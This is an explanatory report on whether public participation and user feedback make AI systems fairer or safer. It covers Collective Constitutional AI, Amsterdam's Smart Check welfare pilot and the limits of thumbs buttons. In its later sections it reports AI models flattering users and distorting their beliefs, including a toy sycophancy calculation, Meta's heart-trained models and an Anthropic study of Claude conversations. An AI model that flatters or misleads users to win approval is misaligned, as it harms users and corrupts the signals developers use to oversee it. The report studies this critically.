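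Experts also disagree when they rate a model's answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied safety testing for mental health chatbots and found that experts reached different verdicts because of their professional frameworks, not their demographic groups. Replacing the public with specialists would therefore still leave disagreements, though different ones.

A developer could treat an answer as unsafe whenever any group objects to it. That would protect people whose objections would otherwise be outvoted. In the data that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, this rule would flag a comment congratulating Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality", which 11 of 15 raters in one group of countries found harmful but only 1 of 5 in another. But it would also flag the comment about the Catholic Church, and a model trained this way might refuse to criticise any institution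 that some group reveres. Whether a chatbot should protect believers from such criticism is a question about values, and more ratings would only show how many people hold each view.

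## Does participatory input make AI systems fairer or safer?

There is some evidence, from very few studies, that participatory input can make an AI system fairer, but hardly any that it makes systems safer. In one controlled experiment, a model trained on rules from the public gave less biased answers on a standard test. Most other studies describe how people took part without measuring what difference it made.

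A convincing test would compare two versions of the same system in use, one built with people's input and one without. For example, a city could test whether advice from welfare claimants makes its fraud-detection software fairer by building the software both ways, assigning applications to the two versions at random, and counting how many innocent people each version flagged in each group. The version without the advice should have the same budget to spend on something else, such as extra testing by experts. Otherwise, any improvement might come only from the extra work. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

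Many studies of participatory input compare a new system with whatever came before it, so any other change could explain the difference. Many also measure test scores or participants' opinions, which may not reflect how the system affects people once it is in use.

Better outcomes are only one reason to involve people. Some mainly want to give people real power, and they would call a project that did so a success even if the system's error rate stayed the same.

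### Rules written by the public

The study closest to the ideal test is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. A model writes two answers to a request, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices are then used to train the model, much as raters' choices are in RLHF.

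In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote a second constitution from the public's suggestions. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

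Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off topic. For example, the researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution could not give the model a way to do that.

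To choose among the rest, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723, even though nearly 80 percent of all participants agree. A statement reaches the cut-off if about 85 percent of each group supports it. This rule prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also leaves out the subjects that divide them.

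The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. The two shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people, and more of it described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps.

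| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, judged by raters | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness, judged by raters | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the text provided. For example, the text might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them struggled with his phone. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution did this less in every category than the model trained on Anthropic's. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which only the public's principles mention.

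The nine improvements may not be independent, because all nine scores come from the same two models and a single change in behaviour could have moved them all. If they were independent, like coin tosses, luck would produce nine out of nine only once in 512 tries. One possible change is a greater tendency to decline to answer. The model with the public's constitution refused more often on questions about political opinions, and the right response in the bias test is also to say that the text doesn't give the answer. This caution is useful when someone asks for an unfounded guess, but it is little evidence of whether the model would give a disabled job applicant advice as good as anyone else's.

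The experiment shows the effect of changing the rules, but not whether it mattered that the public wrote them. An Anthropic employee could also have written the principle "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible". To isolate the public's contribution, the researchers would have needed a third constitution, newly written by specialists with the same time and the same limit of 95 ideas. The public did, however, notice that accessibility was missing from the existing list.

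The harmlessness scores slightly favoured Anthropic's constitution. They work like chess ratings, so a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant and treat the models as roughly equal. (Their table labels this score "harmfulness", but their text treats a higher score as better.)

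All the participants were American, and the researchers did not study ordinary users' experiences with the two models. They reported only one model for each constitution, so it's unclear how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ by chance. They recommended trying the method with other populations, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same controls. OpenAI's collective alignment study covered more countries but did not report a matched pair of models.

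### Dividing up donated food

An older project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, let participants design much of an algorithm themselves. The charity collects unsold food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose where each donation went, and one person might handle more than 100 on a busy day. They often picked organisations for convenience or because they had used them recently, and 20 percent of the recipients ended up with 70 percent of the donations.

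In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing a replacement with staff, donors, volunteers and people from the recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation, such as a nearby one in a rich area or a distant one in a poor area. Software used the answers to estimate how much each person cared about distance, poverty and other factors. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 15 of them stayed long enough to choose between their rules and the software's estimate.

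When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The algorithm turns the ranks into points, so that with three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. It then adds up the points, weighted by group. The participants set these weights themselves, and on average they gave staff 46 percent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. A member of staff still makes the final choice from the top twelve.

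*WeBuildAI* tested its algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. It measured inequality on a scale from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one organisation gets them all. The staff's choices scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. The algorithm also shortened the typical trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5 and sent donations to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent instead of 18.3.

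These are good results, but the comparison is with busy staff, not with an algorithm the researchers designed alone. Choosing recipients at random scored 32, which is even more equal, so much of the improvement in equality may have come from departing from the staff's habits. The researchers could also have decided on their own to favour poor areas. And because they used old records, they could not tell whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

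Participation corrected a false assumption among staff, who had believed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave as much weight to need as to travel time. A developer who had spoken only to staff would probably have built that assumption into the algorithm.

All the participants said that the process made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer came to trust the charity less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income. The people who receive the food did not take part, and the researchers relied on staff at food pantries and similar places to speak for them. This was partly because the charity had no contact details for the recipients and partly because the recipients knew little about how the food arrived. All but one of the participants were white.

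### Tracing the claims in reviews

Reviews of the field can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) states that case studies demonstrate improvements in logistics, clinical decision support and public-sector recommender systems, but gives no figures for any of the three.

For logistics, Magana Arango and Shilton's *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* cites a report by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and describes two projects from Nesta's work. In one, emergency responders labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and then checked how accurately a model sorted them. In the other, clinicians checked whether a model recognised known cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and developers adjusted the model in response. Both projects assessed accuracy, but the descriptions include no comparison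 with a model built without the responders or clinicians, and no count of people rescued or patients who survived.

The claim about recommender systems is based on a 2021 paper by Joseph Donia and James Shaw. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) appears to cite the same paper on the limits of participation in healthcare.

Magana Arango and Shilton looked at 95 participatory projects and call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". They distinguish trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, which a system has if it deserves that trust. People who help build a system may learn enough about it to trust it, as happened in Pittsburgh, but people who weren't involved gain this trust only indirectly, if at all.

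*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), a newer review, also provides little evidence on whether participation makes AI systems fairer or safer. It selected 26 papers from research on how people interact with computers. In 18 of them, participation centred on defining the problem, and only four focused on systems already in use. The projects mostly produced ideas, methods and discussion instead of working AI. The review covered only papers with both "design" and "justice" in their summaries, so it could have missed trials published in engineering or medical journals. But even these researchers, who care a lot about fairness, rarely follow a system long enough to see whom it helps or harms.

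### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a rare case where we can see what happened after affected people gave their advice, because the city tested its system on real welfare applicants and disclosed the results. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained performance data and several versions of the software. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment.

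When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. An investigation can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

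A Dutch national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model that shows how each factor affects an applicant's risk score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits.

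In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to its feedback, the city cut the number of factors, removing some that could cause bias, such as age. After two more meetings, the council still opposed the plan. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

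A system with a fairly low error rate can still flag mostly innocent people when what it looks for is rare. At a fraud rate of 3 percent, 30 of 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A hypothetical system that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 24 guilty people and 97 innocent ones. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the share of applications worth checking was probably higher than 3 percent.

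The city went ahead. Its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

To test for bias, the city compared the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged:

share wrongly flagged = people wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

Amsterdam's first welfare fraud model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones on recent applications, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. By another measure, the model looked less fair to Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, 39.6 percent of the Dutch had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need checking, making a model fairer by one measure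 can make it less fair by another. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was a value judgement, and welfare claimants could have had useful opinions on it without knowing any statistics.

The city's data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. They did the reverse for cases that had not needed it. This nearly removed the gap between nationalities, but only temporarily.

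| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one |
| Adjusted model, before release | Men; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Adjusted model, live pilot | Women (22 percent more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

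In the 2023 live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, with real consequences for the people it flagged. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports says the city could have fixed the excess investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but the new bias was harder to explain.

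Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In the city's public Algorithm Register, the *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better judgement than staff among its advantages. The entry does not mention the Participation Council.

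The figures also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What Amsterdam can tell us about participation

The pilot cannot show whether the council's advice made Smart Check fairer. The city never ran a version that kept age and the other removed factors, so removing them may have reduced the final model's bias or made no difference. The pilot's failure also doesn't show that consultation is useless, because the city rejected the council's main recommendation.

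If the city had taken that advice, it would have avoided most of the cost, and the model would not have wrongly flagged people in the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. But one correct warning is limited evidence of good judgement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. A group that would object to every such system can't help distinguish good ones from bad ones. The council's point that fraud was rare is more useful, because anyone could have checked it in advance.

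Cancelling the project did not make Amsterdam's welfare system fair either. Caseworkers went back to doing the first check, which the city's own analysis had found was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The council had long said that the existing process discriminated. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. A consultation about an algorithm did not cover those problems, much as the choices offered to the mothers in Arnstein's article on participation did not include free health insurance.

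Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says Amsterdam followed all the advice in the responsible-AI playbook, including consulting welfare recipients, but the bias came back in the live pilot. The adjusted model had looked fair in an earlier test on the previous year's applications. Besides consulting people, a city needs to measure how its software affects real applicants and be willing to stop using it.

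### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against participation-washing, or involving people mainly for show. They argue that much participation in AI is unpaid work. For example, people who pick out photos to prove to a website that they aren't robots may also be labelling training data. The researchers want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay those who agree. They also worry about short consultations, because experts can hold a workshop and then ignore the results. They prefer long partnerships in which communities share in the design, though they doubt that companies can do this well.

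The charge that participation is an empty exercise fits Amsterdam only in part, because the city made real changes at the council's request. But describing Smart Check as "developed with welfare recipients" would have been literally true and badly misleading, since the council could influence which factors the model used but not whether the city used it.

General-purpose models make the problem harder. Lupetti and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any one community can shape a model meant to work for almost everyone. Welfare claimants in Amsterdam could at least argue about 15 factors, but they would have far fewer specifics to argue about in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

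One reply to the critics is that people with little power can still find faults, as the testers of Be My AI did. This is a good reason to consult people even when a developer will not share decisions, but it doesn't justify calling the result democratic. A developer can avoid confusing consultation with democracy by saying beforehand which decisions are open, and afterwards what it changed and what it refused to change. OpenAI partly did this in its collective alignment study.

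Another reply is that many decisions don't suit a vote among participants. Some are questions of fact, such as whether a model mixes up left and right on a medical scan, and others are legal questions, such as whether a city may use risk scores to decide whom to investigate. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace democratic institutions, especially where the state uses force against people. Amsterdam's Participation Council was an advisory body without the authority to decide for all the city's residents. The elected city council had that authority, but its members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

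Birhane and colleagues also point out that some benefits of participation, such as confidence, new skills and stronger communities, develop slowly and are hard to measure. This is a fair objection to judging every project by cost-benefit analysis. But a developer who says that participation made its system less biased is making a claim about error rates, which it can measure.

The charge of exploitation mostly doesn't apply to projects that participants run themselves. More than 400 people from over 20 countries formed a community called Masakhane to work on machine translation for African languages. They collected the text, built models, judged the translations, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. In New Zealand, the Māori community recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, then refused to let companies have it. Both projects improved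 fairness in a simple sense, by creating resources for languages that technology companies had neglected. Companies can still exploit Masakhane by building profitable products from the work it shares freely.

### Why there is less evidence about safety

Fairness is about how a system treats different groups, while safety is about how often and how badly it harms anyone. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. For example, a welfare algorithm that wrongly flags 20 percent of applicants in every group is fair by Amsterdam's measure, but it still harms the applicants it wrongly flags.

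The few results that bear on safety are mixed. The public's constitution reduced the model's bias, but raters did not judge the model more harmless. Ali and colleagues found that the choice of raters slightly changed how toxic a model's answers were, but they did not check whether fewer users were harmed.

Serious harms are rare, so a trial needs a huge number of users to detect a change in them. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 20 percent of applicants from a minority group, and participation reduces this to 15 percent. A trial with about 900 applicants from the group for each version of the system would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and participation reduces this by a fifth. To have the same chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 350,000 conversations for each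 version, and someone would have to work out which advice was dangerous.

Researchers therefore tend to count the faults that people find. In 2023 the US government backed a large exercise at Defcon, a security conference, in which experts and invited members of the public tried to make language models go wrong. Magana Arango and Shilton say that exercises like this can make a system more trustworthy if its developers then fix the faults. This condition matters because a long list of faults shows only that people were good at finding them, which doesn't make anyone safer. Developers have to repair each fault, check that the repair works for other users, and make sure it hasn't caused a new problem, as Amsterdam's adjustment may have done.

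A smaller test could still show how much harmful behaviour users' reports help remove, at least in the laboratory. Before release, a developer could have experts and ordinary users look for faults separately, with the same budget, and record which serious faults only the users found. It could then fix those faults in one version, leave them in a copy that it never releases, and compare how much harmful behaviour each produces in response to the same realistic requests.

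## What do feedback buttons capture, and what do they miss?

After release, users usually report faults to the developer by pressing a thumbs-down button under the answer. These buttons are good at catching faults that annoy the user, but poor at catching harms that the user doesn't notice, doesn't mind or doesn't suffer.

### From the user to the product team

Suppose a woman is selling a second-hand child's car seat online and uses the site's AI tool to write the description. She enters only the brand and colour. The tool adds that the seat has never been in an accident, which she doesn't know to be true. A buyer could rely on that claim, and a seat that has been in a crash may not protect a child in another.

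She first has to notice the sentence, which she may not do if she is listing 20 things that evening. If she does notice, the easiest response is to delete it. That solves her problem, but the developer will learn about it only by comparing the tool's drafts with what sellers publish.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 products with features that use AI to generate content such as text and images. As of March 2025, eight gave users no way to report a fault or give other feedback on the feature. These included AI features from Tripadvisor and Yelp, and one from eBay, which took part in the study. Some of the other products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their phone apps.

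Users may not think thumbs buttons are meant for a problem like theirs. Researchers asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype feedback tool. Each participant watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined a particular problem with it, and showed how they would tell eBay. Participants whose imagined answer was unhelpful or irrelevant readily chose the thumbs. But some of those with a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked in the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Some participants expected to tell the chatbot itself. The people working on the model may therefore never see the most serious complaints.

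Pressing thumbs-down often opens a form with a list of possible problems. Every list covered the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy or tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some forms put those options in a second menu, and some used jargon such as "overactive refusal". Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical injury, not online threats such as harassment. The woman with the car seat would probably choose "inaccurate", which is correct but groups her report with complaints about minor errors, such as the wrong shade of blue.

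She can also explain the problem in her own words, although most people don't. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4 percent of which contained any feedback on the answers. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong". Button presses can be even rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated only about 200 of its roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6 percent.

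Someone on the product team then has to read her report, connect it with similar ones and reproduce the fault. The team might stop the tool from making claims the seller didn't enter, add a warning, or decide the problem is too rare to fix. The team may not have a procedure for deciding. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops where participants said it was unclear what should happen once someone finds an anomaly.

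Feedback is lost at each step, but a large product can still collect enough to reveal a common fault. Suppose the tool invents the same claim for 1,000 sellers. If 300 notice, 30 of those press thumbs-down and 10 of those explain why, the team has ten comments about the same fault, which is plenty if one person sees them all. At the same rates, a fault that affects 50 sellers would produce one or two thumbs-downs and probably no explanation.

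### How far to trust the eBay study

A test with 13 people can show that a form can confuse users, but not how often it does. All the participants were American eBay users aged 36 to 70, and more than half had used the site for over 15 years. They had also agreed to report an imaginary problem, so the test can't show how many people would bother to report a real one. The 40 products were free, available in English and mostly popular. Less popular products from smaller companies may well have worse forms, and any of the 40 products' forms may have changed since March 2025.

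eBay was closely involved. It funded two of the four researchers through a grant and employed the other two. It also supplied the 24 staff who assessed a dozen existing feedback tools, and it edited the manuscript to remove confidential information. The two researchers from outside the company ran the user tests and analysed the results, to reduce bias. The study does criticise common industry practice and lists an eBay product among those with no feedback mechanism. eBay's influence is more likely to have affected the recommendations, which have to suit a company that processes a lot of feedback.

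Frik and colleagues suggest merging "stereotyping or bias" and "offensive or inappropriate" into a single option, "offensive or biased", because participants who chose the first also chose the second. This would make the form easier to use, but a developer who wanted to count complaints about bias would have to read the comments. The researchers also recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" link for people who don't think the thumbs are serious enough, and keeping the options for harm even if few people choose them. They did not test the new design in a live product, so nobody knows yet whether it would bring in more reports of harm.

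There is some evidence that better design improves feedback in general. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of checking whether an answer is right. They then built an interface to help users overcome these barriers. In a test with 20 people, participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT.

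### What people tell ChatGPT's developer

A checkbox for harmful answers may not be enough to get people to report them. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The feedback form then had checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI had publicly asked users to report harmful answers. But among the 152 respondents who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the five listed motives. When the researchers gave extra weight to each person's main motive, contributing to AI development scored 159 and social or ethical concerns scored 32.

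Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the form's design encourages quick, individual comments about performance. Users could not discuss a problem with each other through the form or change their feedback later. This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because all the respondents used the same form. They may simply have seen more wrong answers than harmful ones.

The respondents were also unusual. More than three-quarters were under 35, and about a fifth had worked in AI or data science. The researchers had sought out people who had sent feedback, so we can't infer from the 76 percent who had used the thumbs how common this is among ordinary users. Of the 78 respondents who had never sent any feedback through the interface, 27 said they had not known they could. Only 17 of the 152 people who had written comments had received any follow-up from OpenAI, which gave the others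 little reason to keep writing.

### Harms that users don't report

Even a perfect feedback form would depend on users recognising a problem. A blind user may not know that an app has misread a medicine label, and a tenant may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that says she has 21 days to appeal against an eviction when she has only 14. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right, but were less likely to answer correctly when it was wrong. The users most likely to be misled are therefore probably among the least likely to complain.

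Some errors are impossible to see from a single conversation. If a chatbot advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than equally qualified men, each woman sees a number that seems reasonable. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern about incident reports, which may miss a harm spread over thousands of people.

Users may also like an answer that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an AI model to look for conversations with Claude that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In a separate set of Claude conversations, the researchers found about 50 cases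 of people who had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories. Most of these people still held the beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings can't show that they liked the harmful part. The researchers also don't know how the same people would have rated an answer that challenged them. But if users had found these conversations obviously harmful, the share of thumbs-ups should have been lower, as it was when people expressed regret about acting on Claude's advice.

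When users intend harm, their ratings can mislead developers about safety. A fraudster who asks for a text message that sounds like a bank's has no reason to report a convincing one. He might press thumbs-down if the model refuses, and the developer would receive a complaint about a safeguard that worked. Developers have to look for misuse themselves, but participants in the NIST workshops said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service.

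Feedback buttons record only the user's reaction, but the person harmed may be someone else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The person Claude described was not there to disagree or to rate the response.

Other harms appear only after the conversation ends. A man might be delighted with a contract that a chatbot drafts for him, then discover in a dispute a year later that it leaves out his right to cancel. He is unlikely to go back and find the old conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues faced a similar problem when they found about 50 cases in which people regretted sending messages that Claude had written or helped with. They could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

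Severe events can be too rare to show up in ratings. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user once in a million conversations, and users rate 2 percent of conversations, as they did with Cider Chat. The developer would then get, on average, one rating of such a conversation in every 50 million. People may be more willing to report something terrible, but a suicidal user may be in no state to do so. If the user leaves only a thumbs-down, the developer can't tell it from a complaint about a bad recipe.

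Many dissatisfied users leave, as people may do when a voice assistant can't recognise their speech. The developer can see that they left but not why, and their departure can raise the measured satisfaction rate. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the dissatisfied ones leave, the rate rises from 70 to about 88 percent, although the product is no better. Surveying everyone may not help much, since one participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

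Developers can get more information by analysing what users type. *Reading Between the Lines* looked for signs of satisfaction or frustration in people's replies to Cider Chat. This was possible for about 67 percent of conversations, compared with the 2 percent that had a thumbs rating. But the method still depends on what the user thinks of the answer, so it would count the tenant with the wrong deadline as satisfied.

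### What feedback finds that laboratory tests miss

Laboratory tests can catch an answer that gives the wrong deadline, because the testers know the right one. But the tests can easily miss new uses, such as asking ChatGPT for personal advice. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey, 21 percent of respondents were already using it for personal advice or emotional support. A written complaint can reveal a new use because people often explain what they were trying to do.

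Users also notice offence that outsiders miss. In Portugal, "rapariga" is an ordinary word for a girl, but in parts of Brazil it means a prostitute. A tester in Lisbon could approve a children's story containing the word that a mother in Recife would report at once. She needs no special knowledge of AI to do so, and in her comment she could tell the developer exactly what to change.

Accessibility faults can be equally obvious to the people they affect. If an update removes the label from a button, a blind person's screen reader may announce only "button". Sighted testers would not notice the fault, but blind users could find it within minutes. The developer needs to offer another way to complain, such as a phone number or an email address, in case the unlabelled button is the one for sending feedback.

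Feedback is also good for detecting sudden changes, because many people notice them at about the same time. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and by late August they had led Anthropic to open an investigation, which found three bugs in the systems that run the model.

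Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules also made the bugs harder to investigate. The rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down can therefore help even without a comment, because it can give engineers access to the conversation they need to reproduce a fault.

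Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. The symptoms varied because Anthropic had made three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting different users at different times, but this variation could have made the complaints look like noise. One change was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared it at every turn instead, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

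In both cases, users were right that something had changed, but Anthropic needed weeks to find out what. Users could easily notice these faults because their work was going badly. An update that made Claude slightly more willing to help fraudsters might not have produced any complaints.

Nobody seems to have measured how well user feedback detects each kind of problem, so the table gives rough judgements.

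| Problem | Chance that user feedback reveals it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden drop in quality after an update | High | Many users notice at about the same time |
| Broken accessibility | High if users have another way to complain | The fault stops people from doing something |
| Local offence | Fairly high if there are enough local users | Users recognise it immediately |
| Unexpected new use | Medium | Users have to describe what they were doing |
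| Rare, severe event | Low | Few people rate conversations, though one detailed report may be enough |
| Harm that appears later | Low | The conversation is over |
| Error the user can't recognise | Low | The answer looks right |
| Harm to someone else | Low | The person harmed has no button |
| Problem that makes people leave | Low | The developer doesn't learn the reason |
| Harmful answer the user likes | Very low | The user may give it a thumbs-up |
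| Misuse the user intends | Very low | The user wants the harmful result |

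## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval?

Training a model on users' ratings teaches it to give more of the answers people like, including harmful ones that a developer who only reads the ratings may overlook. When Meta trained versions of its chatbot partly on users' heart reactions, those versions earned more hearts but scored lower for helpfulness, and the most heavily trained one kept saying goodbye for no reason. Models also flatter people for other reasons, so keeping users' ratings out of training would not end flattery.

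### A toy example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The developer gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for quality and another for the approval it is likely to get, then combines them:

total = quality + *w* × approval

The weight *w* is how much the developer cares about approval.

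| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

The flattering answer loses 0.2 for quality and gains 0.6 × *w* for approval, so it scores higher when *w* is more than one third. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so above that weight the model learns to praise bad plans.

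The tipping point varies by question. If flattery lowers quality by only 0.02 and raises approval by 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes 0.05. As *w* increases, it therefore changes the answers where flattery seems nearly harmless before those where flattery lowers quality more. This assumes that the developer measures quality correctly. If the person scoring the answers also misses the flaw in the plan, both answers might get 0.8 for quality, and the flattering one would score higher at any weight above zero.

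### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give an answer a heart by pressing and holding it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained models at Meta on these hearts. They wanted to learn from ordinary users because paid raters, who follow the company's guidelines, may want different things from users.

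They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5 percent. This doesn't show that answers that earn hearts bring people back, since enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and keep using the chatbot.

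Users gave a heart to only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10 percent of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user liked it. Given one new answer with a heart and one without, the reward model would score the one with a heart higher about 85 percent of the time.

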